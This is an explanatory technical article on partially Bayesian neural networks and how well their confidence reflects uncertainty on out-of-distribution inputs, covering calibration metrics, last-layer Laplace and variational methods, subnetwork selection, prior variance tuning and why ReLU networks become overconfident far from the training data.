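# Partially Bayesian neural networks and their uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

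## What should a network's confidence mean on inputs unlike its training data?

A partially Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a fixed value for each of the others. An ordinary network has a single value for every weight. A fully Bayesian network has a distribution over all of them, which takes a great deal of computation when there are millions of weights. People who build partially Bayesian networks mostly want confidence to drop on inputs unlike the training data, without requiring as much computation as a fully Bayesian network.

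A classifier always returns an answer, even when no answer fits. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle also assigns a photograph of a house number to one of the ten. The user's only warning is the probability attached to the answer, so it matters what that probability means.

### From weights to a probability

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers before the last one form the feature map, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer uses the features to compute one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2,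 1 and 0 become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Training looks for weights that give the correct labels a high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior, a distribution over weights that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. The posterior is the same distribution after the data have made some settings more plausible and others less. Ordinary training keeps only the most probable setting under the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. Bayesian prediction averages over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

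$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $w$ the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data. The integral gives the posterior predictive, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size. In practice, one draws some weight settings from an approximate posterior, runs the network with each and averages the probabilities.

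Averaging matters most where data are scarce. Suppose a process produces class 1 or class 2 with an unknown frequency, and the only observation so far is class 1. The best-fitting point estimate of class 1's frequency is then 100%. Under a flat prior, many lower frequencies remain plausible, and the average over the posterior is two thirds. With no observations, the average is one half. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, use this calculation to distinguish regions with dense training data, where the prior's pull towards one half is negligible, from regions with none, where that pull is desirable even though it biases the estimate. On this view, confidence far from the data should return to what one would have believed without them.

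### Calibration holds for a population

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps in one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the bins' sizes:

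$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of predictions. Add to the 100 predictions above another 100 made at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, and the ECE is 0.05. The measure has a known weakness. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies has perfect calibration and is useless.

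Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not reward that trick. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If a network makes 100 two-class predictions at 90% confidence and 80 are right, its NLL is 0.545. At 80% confidence, it would be 0.500. Expected NLL is lowest only when the network gives the true probabilities. However, a few very bad predictions can raise NLL a lot, because $-\ln p$ is 4.6 for a correct label given 1% probability and 0.1 for one given 90%.

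Both numbers depend on the inputs as well as the network. For example, a network that makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right is calibrated on those inputs. If half of them were easy (50 of 50 right) and half hard (40 of 50 right), the same network would be right only 80% of the time on hard inputs alone, still at 90% confidence. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that a single test set can hide this problem, because regions dense with data dominate the average. In their experiments, predictions fitted well in the bulk of the test data but often poorly in its thin tails.

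In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, and it worked well on test data from the same source. But when Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied it to corrupted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the calibration error rose with the severity of the corruption.

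Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of the test images in the large ImageNet collection with an ECE of 0.094, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancels the underconfidence of uncorrected models and improves their calibration. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that would offset this effect. For EVA, another recent model, it raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two heaviest levels of corruption.

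A correction fitted on clean data contains no information about how later inputs will differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation images, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 under cloud corruption before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Placing a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) on top of the network roughly halved the signed calibration error under heavy cloud, at comparable accuracy.

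Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the recalibration data worked best under shift. However, improvements under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. The one-observation example has the same trade-off, since caution in regions without data introduces a bias.

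### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. The term covers situations with little in common, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

The easiest kind of unfamiliar input to treat mathematically is a point multiplied by a large number. When the multiplier is large enough, a ReLU network's logits grow roughly in proportion to it, and softmax turns the widening gaps between them into near certainty. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 66.5%; logits of 20, 10 and 0 give more than 99.99%. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition, confidence tends to 100% for almost every starting point. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) test this case in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, using images of random noise multiplied by 100 or 2,000.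 The scaled inputs are no longer images, and a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 255 can never be that far from the training data, but they test how a network behaves in problems where inputs have no upper limit.

A guarantee about infinitely distant inputs does not cover gaps between clusters of training data, because an input in a gap may lie no farther out than the training points. Random training-test splits do not test these gaps either, since they scatter the test points among the training points. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore built "gap splits" from standard tabular datasets. They sorted the rows by one input variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the two outer thirds, then repeated this for every variable. The held-out rows have true answers, so one can score predictions on them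 by log-likelihood.

Corrupted images also keep their labels: a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of distortion at five strengths each, so one can track accuracy and calibration as the damage grows. Ideally, uncertainty would rise in step with the errors. If a corruption doesn't reduce accuracy, there is no reason for confidence to fall. The same applies to the scanner and region changes that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, although natural shifts can also change how common each class is.

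When inputs come from new classes or a wholly different dataset, the correct label is not among the network's options. In a standard test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then show it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Accuracy is necessarily zero, so calibration in the ordinary sense is of little use. A fully cautious network would spread its probability evenly over the ten classes, giving a confidence of 10%. Researchers instead measure how confident the network is and whether it is less confident than on familiar images, neither of which requires labels.

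### Noise, ignorance and mutual information

A network may predict 50/50 for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and no amount of training data would settle which. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data could remove. Unfamiliar inputs should raise epistemic uncertainty.

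A single probability vector cannot separate them. A collection of plausible models can, and the standard tool is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero for a certain prediction and about 0.69 for 50/50. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual decomposition:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\bigr]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\bigl[p(y \mid x, w)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

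The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the individual models' entropies. What remains is the mutual information between label and weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. Two equally plausible models are enough to see it work:

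| Probabilities from the two models | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 50/50 | 74.5/25.5 | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |

If one model predicts 90/10 and another predicts 10/90, their average is 50/50, the same as when both models predict 50/50. A user who sees only the average can't distinguish these cases, although learning which model is right would remove about 0.37 nats of uncertainty in the first case and none in the second. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates a case that resembles a third pair, with predictions of 99/1 and 50/50, in which it is unclear whether the input is ambiguous at all.

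When the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and the epistemic part is the variance of the mean predictions across the models.

Mutual information can also be interpreted in terms of regret, the extra error a model makes over the best possible predictor on the same input. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for an exact Bayesian predictor, mutual information equals the expected regret when error is measured by log loss (the same $-\ln p$ as in NLL). This equality depends on averaging over the model's own posterior. If the posterior is a poor approximation, or leaves out the models that would have disagreed, mutual information can be small while the true regret is large. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling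 convention, because the same variability may count as either depending on the choice of model and features.

### Ranking and calibration come apart

Experiments on OOD inputs mostly use two measures. Mean maximum confidence is the average, over a set of inputs, of the largest class probability. Lower is better on inputs from unknown classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score, such as one minus the confidence or the mutual information, ranks OOD inputs above familiar ones. It is the probability that a random OOD input has a higher score than a random familiar one. Random scores give 50% on average, and 0% means that every familiar input has a higher score than every OOD input.

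AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be perfect even when confidence on unknown classes is far too high. A network with 99% confidence on every familiar image and 98% on every image of an unknown class has an AUROC of 100%. Milder cases occur in practice. In the 2020 experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, an ordinary MAP network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 95.8% on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, yet its mean maximum confidence on them was 62.5%. Last-layer Laplace, which replaces the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values, lowered that confidence to 45.9% but raised the AUROC only to 96.4%. Most of the gain was therefore in the level of confidence. The ratings that Gillis and Trappenberg assigned in 2026 are consistent with this. They give last-layer Laplace a middling grade for calibration and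 a low one for OOD detection, near the plain softmax baseline. They present such grades as rough placements, drawn from studies that are not directly comparable.

Conversely, a network can have perfect calibration and an AUROC of only 50%, for example if it returns 80% confidence on every image and is right 80% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike. The AUROC was even lower in the 2020 experiments, where Kristiadi and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network that separated two CIFAR-100 classes. The network's mean maximum confidence was 74.5% on test images and 100% on noise multiplied by 100, and its AUROC was 0%.

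Grefsrud and colleagues found a related pattern in 2025 when they tested six methods, four of them based on deep learning, on artificial data with two input variables. All six were reasonably calibrated on the test data, most of which lay within about 30 units of the origin. But at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the predictions from ensembles (several networks trained separately) and Monte Carlo dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off) had a spread of about zero. None of the four deep-learning methods gave consistently higher uncertainty away from the data. The test problems were small, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond them, but the results show that good calibration on test data doesn't guarantee higher uncertainty elsewhere.

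### What a partly Bayesian network can register

A partially Bayesian network averages only over models that share the same fixed weights. *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) writes the network as $f(x; \theta, \psi)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights with a distribution and $\psi$ for the fixed ones. The posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \psi)$ describes which settings of $\theta$ remain plausible given the data and the fixed weights. The weights are usually divided by layer, as in *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), where a few chosen layers are probabilistic and the rest are deterministic.

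The epistemic uncertainty of such a network therefore includes only disagreement among those settings of a few layers that fit the training data. Two networks trained from different random starts may learn different features and give conflicting answers on a strange image, but a network with a distribution over its last layer alone has one feature map and cannot represent that conflict. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as an inherent limitation of last-layer methods. In the extreme case, the feature map gives a strange image the same features as a training image. Every setting of the last layer then assigns the two images identical probabilities, so the mutual information is also the same for both.

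## How is a network made Bayesian in only some of its layers?

A common method is to train a network in the ordinary way, freeze the earlier layers, and put a distribution over the weights of the last layer alone. If the network predicts a quantity, the last layer is then a Bayesian linear regression on the features that the earlier layers compute, and its posterior has an exact formula. Classifiers need an approximation. Other methods put a distribution over more of the network's weights, or train the earlier layers together with the distribution.

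### Linear regression on fixed features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of $d$ features that the network computes for input $x$. The last layer predicts $\phi(x)^\top w$, and the label is this number plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Give each last-layer weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. After $n$ training examples, the posterior over $w$ is Gaussian with covariance

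$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

and the prediction for a new input has variance

$$\sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

The noise term is aleatoric. The other term is epistemic, and it is large when $\phi(x)$ points in a direction that is rare among the training features.

Suppose there are two features, the noise and prior variances are both 1, and all 100 training examples have features (1, 0). The matrix in brackets is then diagonal, with entries 1 + 100 = 101 and 1 + 0 = 1, so the two weights have posterior variances of 1/101 and 1. An input with features (1, 0) has an epistemic variance of about 0.01. For (0, 1) it is 1, the same as before training. The covariance depends on the training features but not on the labels, which do not appear in the formula. Epistemic variance grows with the square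 of the input's features, reaching 100 for (0, 10).

*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the noise variance depends on the input, so noisy training examples count for less. If the 100 examples above had a noise variance of 25, the first weight's posterior variance would be 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Building the covariance takes time proportional to $nd^2 + d^3$ and storage proportional to $d^2$. Each new prediction takes one pass through the network and about $d^2$ further operations.

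### Last-layer Laplace for classifiers

In a classifier, the posterior over the weights has no exact formula because of the softmax. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. Near its peak, the logarithm of the posterior is close to a downward parabola, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is exactly a downward parabola. The Gaussian is centered on the peak, the MAP setting, which ordinary training has already found. Its width comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves away from its trained value, the data determine that weight well and the Gaussian is narrow.

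For two classes, the curvature of the last layer's loss is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I + H\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained network gives to one of the classes on example $i$. This is the regression formula with $p_i(1-p_i)$ in place of $1/\sigma^2$. An example classified at 50% has a factor of 0.25, but one classified at 99% has a factor of only about 0.01. If the network were 99% confident on all 100 examples above, the first weight would have a variance of about 0.5 instead of 0.01. Confident training examples therefore do little to narrow the distribution.

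Kristiadi and colleagues go through the training data in batches, keep a running average of the curvature, multiply it by the number of examples, add the prior term and invert the result once to get the covariance. With two classes the matrix is small, because it has one row per feature and the large image networks DenseNet-201 and ResNet-152 have 1,920 and 2,048 features. With $d$ features and $k$ classes, the last layer has $dk$ weights. For 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the exact covariance would have about 4 trillion entries.

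The Kronecker-factored version approximates the covariance by combining a $k \times k$ matrix $U$ for the classes with a $d \times d$ matrix $V$ for the features, which together have about 5 million entries. The covariance of the logits is $(\phi^\top V \phi)\,U$. Only the factor in brackets depends on the input, so an unfamiliar input can change the width of the distribution over the logits but not its shape.

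To make a prediction, the model computes the features once, draws many sets of logits from their Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Kristiadi and colleagues used 100 draws. This adds little time because the feature map runs only once. On the CIFAR-10 test set, prediction took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the MAP network and 151 for a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all layers, which needs a new pass through the network for each of its 20 samples. Fitting the last-layer distribution took 23 seconds.

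With two classes, the probit formula makes sampling unnecessary. It approximates the average probability by $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

$$z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)^\top w_{\mathrm{MAP}}}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

The numerator is the trained network's logit, and the denominator grows with the epistemic variance. A logit of 3 corresponds to a confidence of 95.3%. The formula lowers this to 92.7% if the logit's variance is 1, and to 61.6% if it is 100.

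Because the denominator is always positive, $z$ has the same sign as the original logit, and an input at exactly 50% stays there. The decision boundary and the accuracy therefore do not change. This guarantee fails with more than two classes. For example, classes A, B and C might have average logits of 0.1, 0 and 0, with only B's logit extremely uncertain. In about half of the draws, B's logit is very large and B gets nearly all the probability, and in the rest it gets almost none. B's average probability is then about 50% and A's about 26%, although A has the highest average logit. In practice the effect can be negligible. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) reports an accuracy of 92.82% on CIFAR-10 both with and without last-layer Laplace.

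### Training the features and the distribution together

The Laplace approximation takes the feature map as it is. One could instead train the features to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the last layer's prior. But this quantity does not split into a sum over examples, so small batches give biased gradients. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with a lower bound that does split. They describe the last layer by a Gaussian with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and in regression they maximise

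$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y_i \mid \bar w^\top \phi(x_i), \sigma^2\bigr) - \frac{\phi(x_i)^\top S\,\phi(x_i)}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr] - \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second penalises uncertainty about the training examples, and the last, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance between the fitted Gaussian $q$ and the prior $p$. For fixed features, the best $S$ is exactly the regression covariance given earlier, so the two-feature example would again end with variances of 1/101 and 1. Joint training also adjusts the feature map, which can reduce the uncertainty penalty by moving the training features towards directions in which $S$ is small.

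For softmax classifiers the bound is no longer exact, even with the best possible $S$. Harrison and colleagues accept that bias because the resulting loss needs no random sampling. They also propose a generative version, which models the features of each class as a Gaussian and classifies an input by comparing how likely its features are under each one.

Harrison and colleagues describe their method's complexity as quadratic in the width of the last layer. But their softmax version has a separate dense covariance for each class, so 1,000 classes with 2,048 features would require about 4 billion covariance entries. That is a thousandth as many as in the exact Laplace covariance, but hundreds of times as many as in the Kronecker-factored one.

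One can train the feature map together with the last layer, or freeze an already trained feature map and fit only $\bar w$, $S$ and the noise. In joint training, flexible features can adapt until the posterior becomes far too narrow. Harrison and colleagues did not see this in practice, which they attribute to the randomness of small batches. Villecroze and colleagues, whose method learns a more flexible distribution over the last layer, found that joint training worked well for small classifiers but was slow and unstable for larger ones. For the larger classifiers, they trained the network first and the distribution afterwards.

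The variational approach also works for layers other than the last. In the mean-field version, every weight in the chosen layers has its own mean and standard deviation. At each training step, one draws these weights at random, computes the loss, and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and the ordinary weights in the other layers together. The loss includes a KL penalty that pulls the weight distribution towards the prior. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this method doubles the number of learnable parameters when applied to a whole network. In a partially Bayesian network, the number doubles only in the chosen layers.

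The position of the Bayesian layers determines how much compute prediction takes, because each sample requires rerunning the network from the first Bayesian layer onwards. If that is the last layer, all samples can share the features computed before it, but if it is the first, every sample requires a full pass.

### Selecting individual weights

A distribution over a whole layer may include many weights that the data already determine well. In the two-feature example, a distribution over the second weight alone would keep nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty, because the first weight's variance is only 0.01. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* applies this idea to a whole network. Its method starts from a normally trained network, which does not need retraining, and estimates a variance for every weight as if the weights were independent. It then selects the weights with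 the largest variances, fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to them, and leaves the others at their trained values.

The rule for selecting the subnetwork comes from minimising the Wasserstein distance between its posterior and the full network's posterior. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Calculating it exactly would require the full covariance, so the method assumes the weights are independent, but only during selection. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020), the original paper, reports that this is much less harmful than assuming independence in the posterior itself. It also contrasts the rule with pruning, which keeps the weights of largest magnitude because its goal is accuracy.

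A weight with a large variance may have little effect on predictions. If no realistic input activated feature two, its weight would still rank first and take up a place in the subnetwork.

The memory needed to store the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of selected weights, and the time needed for matrix inversion grows with the cube of that number. Daxberger and Nalisnick selected 42,000 of the 11 million weights in ResNet-18, or 0.38%. The covariance matrix for these weights has about 1.8 billion entries, compared with more than 100 trillion for all 11 million.

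*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) describes two changes that the Laplace approximation needs outside the last layer. First, the curvature matrix may have directions of negative curvature, which would imply negative variances, so it is replaced with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which cannot have them. Second, sampled weights can fit the data badly because the true posterior is not Gaussian, so the standard approach treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights around their trained values. Neither change has any effect in the last layer, because the logits are already linear in that layer's weights.

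### Bayesian nodes in every layer

Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, choose which nodes (the units that make up a layer) to make Bayesian. After ordinary training, they rank the nodes in each layer by the sum of the squares of their bias and incoming weights. They then give distributions to the biases of the top few nodes in each layer and to the weights linking these nodes to each other. This favours the nodes that look most important in the trained network, whereas Daxberger and Nalisnick select the weights that the data determine least.

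The prior also depends on the ranking. A weight from node $j$ to node $i$ of the next layer has a prior variance proportional to $1/(ij)^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, the weight from the third node of one layer to the second node of the next has 1/36 of the prior variance of the weight between the layers' first nodes. The prior is called "trace-class" because its variances have a finite sum even in an infinitely wide layer. When only some weights are Bayesian, Carter and Sell scale up the prior variances of those weights so that the total matches that of a fully Bayesian network.

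Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior over the Bayesian weights instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. The algorithm proposes a random change to these weights, guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, the settings it visits follow the posterior. The fixed weights don't need retraining, but sampling can take longer than training did.

In Carter and Sell's small test network, which had two hidden layers of 50 nodes, selecting two nodes per layer made 13 of the 2,701 weights and biases Bayesian. On CIFAR-10, sampling took about 25,000 seconds for the version with Bayesian nodes in every layer, only slightly less than the 26,200 or so for the fully Bayesian network, because each step still needs gradients through the whole network. A version with 24 Bayesian parameters, all in the output layer, took 475 seconds. A third design, which adds the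 output of a small Bayesian network to that of the trained one, took about 5,000 seconds. Carter and Sell had not optimised their code, so better software might reduce the time for the design with Bayesian nodes in every layer.

The table compares the methods for $d$ features, $k$ classes and $s$ selected weights.

| Method | Bayesian weights | Retraining | Memory for the distribution | Prediction |
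|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, exact | Last layer | No | $(dk)^2$ | One pass, then sampled logits or the probit formula |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker-factored | Last layer | No | $d^2 + k^2$ | One pass, then sampled logits |
| Variational last layer | Last layer | Optional | $kd^2$ | One pass |
| Mean-field variational layers | Any chosen layers | Yes | Two numbers per Bayesian weight | One partial or full pass per sample |
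| Subnetwork Laplace | Those with the largest variances | No | $s^2$ | One pass per sample, or a linearised formula |
| Trace-class, mixed | Links between top-ranked nodes | No, but long sampling | $s$ numbers per stored sample | One pass per sample |

### The prior variance sets the scale

All of these methods need a prior variance, and a bad choice can ruin the result. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance and reported a calibration error on CIFAR-10 of 3.6% for last-layer Laplace, compared with 13.1% for the MAP network. When Villecroze and colleagues applied the same approximation to CIFAR-10 with the software library that *Laplace Redux* (2021) introduced, the calibration error rose from 5% to 70%. Accuracy was 93%, so average confidence was only about 23%. A prior variance that was much too large would explain this, but Villecroze and colleagues do not state the value they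 used, and the two groups trained their networks differently.

Raising the prior variance mostly affects directions that the data leave undetermined. If it goes from 1 to 100 in the two-feature regression, the epistemic variance for (0, 1) rises from 1 to 100, while for (1, 0) it stays at about 0.01. Classifiers are affected more near the data, because confident examples contribute little curvature. If a network assigns 99.99% to the correct class on all 100 examples, the probit formula lowers its confidence on them to 99.96% with a prior variance of 1 and to 88% with a prior variance of 100.

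Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, under the probit formula, raising the prior variance never increases confidence on any input, and that confidence returns to that of the MAP network as the variance approaches zero. A single prior variance must therefore be large enough to reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs but small enough to avoid underconfidence on familiar ones.

The most direct choice of prior is the one implied by weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training. If training minimises the sum of the losses plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, then $\lambda$ is the prior precision, $1/\sigma_0^2$. If the software averages the losses instead, the precision is $\lambda$ times the number of examples. For example, with $\lambda = 0.0005$ and 50,000 examples, the precision is 25 and the prior variance is 0.04.

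However, people who download a trained network may not know its coefficient, and many choose the prior after training anyway. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) centres its last-layer Gaussian on weights trained with no prior, which is equivalent to an infinite prior variance, but uses a finite prior variance to compute the covariance. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) also sets the prior precision after training and treats the trained weights as an approximate peak of the new posterior.

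Another option is to choose the precision that maximises the marginal likelihood, which requires no validation data. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give the usual approximation for $m$ Bayesian weights with trained values $\hat w$ and curvature $C$:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert C + \lambda I\rvert + \tfrac{m}{2}\log\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat w\rVert^2$$

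The two middle terms penalise a wide prior that the data narrow sharply, and the last term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights. In the two-feature regression, the second weight has no curvature and a trained value of zero, so it drops out of the formula. If the first weight has a trained value of 2, the formula gives a prior variance of about 4, which is also the variance of the second weight. So the uncertainty about a feature never seen in training depends on the typical size of the other weights.

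The formula assumes that the trained weights are at the peak of the posterior under the prior being evaluated. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) tested what happens when they are not. LoRA fine-tunes a large model through a small set of added weights. When those weights were trained without a prior, the marginal likelihood gave precisions orders of magnitude below the paper's own estimate. When they were trained under a prior, the later choice of precision mattered much less, and all the methods reached a similar NLL.

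The uncertainty estimate can also depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. Pal and Rai proved that this can still change the selected prior precision. Their example is a network with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both Bayesian. With both weights equal to 1, noise variance 1 and 100 inputs of value 1, their formula gives a prior variance of about 2. After the rescaling, it gives about 100. The last layer has the same problem if the prior variance stays fixed. Multiplying feature two by ten turns (0, 1) into (0, 10), and the epistemic variance rises from 1 to 100 although the trained network computes the same function. Pal and Rai therefore put the network into a standard form, with a fixed balance between incoming and outgoing weights, before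 fitting the Gaussian. They proved that the result then no longer depends on the original scaling.

One can also choose the prior precision using validation data. Kim and colleagues set aside part of the training set, compare candidate precisions by their NLL on it, and then recompute the covariance from the whole training set. Kristiadi and colleagues object that validation inputs lie close to the training data. In the two-feature regression, if every validation input has the features (1, 0), prior variances of 1 and 100 give almost identical predictions, so the NLL can't be used to choose between them.

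Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add inputs that are clearly unfamiliar. Their rule chooses the prior variance that minimises

$$\text{NLL on validation data} \;-\; \beta \times \text{average entropy on noise images}$$

with $\beta = 0.25$ in their experiments. The noise images have random pixel values and need no labels. The first term keeps confidence high on familiar images, while the second rewards a prior variance large enough to make predictions on noise close to uniform. But the rule adjusts only one number, and the relative uncertainty of different directions still comes mostly from the curvature. A prior variance that works for random pixels may be too small for photographs of an unknown class, whose features can lie much closer to those of the training data. The rule also gives last-layer Laplace an advantage in tests on scaled-up noise, since the tuning images come from the same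 kind of source.

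## Why does a distribution over the last layer limit confidence far from the data?

As an input moves very far from the training data, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%. With a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, confidence levels off below 100%, because the uncertainty about the logit grows at the same rate as the logit. However, confidence can level off anywhere between chance and near certainty.

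### Why scaling an input produces certainty

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Take a two-class network with a single input $x$ and the logit $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. Below 0, both units are off and the logit is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the logit is $3x$. Above 1, both are on and the logit is $2x + 1$. The logit is therefore made of straight pieces that join where a unit switches on or off.

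The same holds with many inputs and layers. As long as the same units stay on, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Each pattern of active units applies in one region of input space. There are finitely many of these regions, and each is convex with flat sides.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$, so that it travels outwards along a straight line from the origin. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\delta\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of each other class $j$ by a gap that grows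 in proportion to $\delta$, and its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\delta g_j + b_j}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1,$$

where $g_j > 0$ is the difference in slope and $b_j$ is a constant.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every starting point, provided no region's $V$ has two identical rows. The exceptions are starting points in the rare directions where two classes tie for the steepest slope. The small example violates the condition when $x$ is negative, because the logit is then constant, and confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a normally trained network would violate the condition in its outermost regions. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling.

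The multiplier can be small. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier over 10,000 images was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN.

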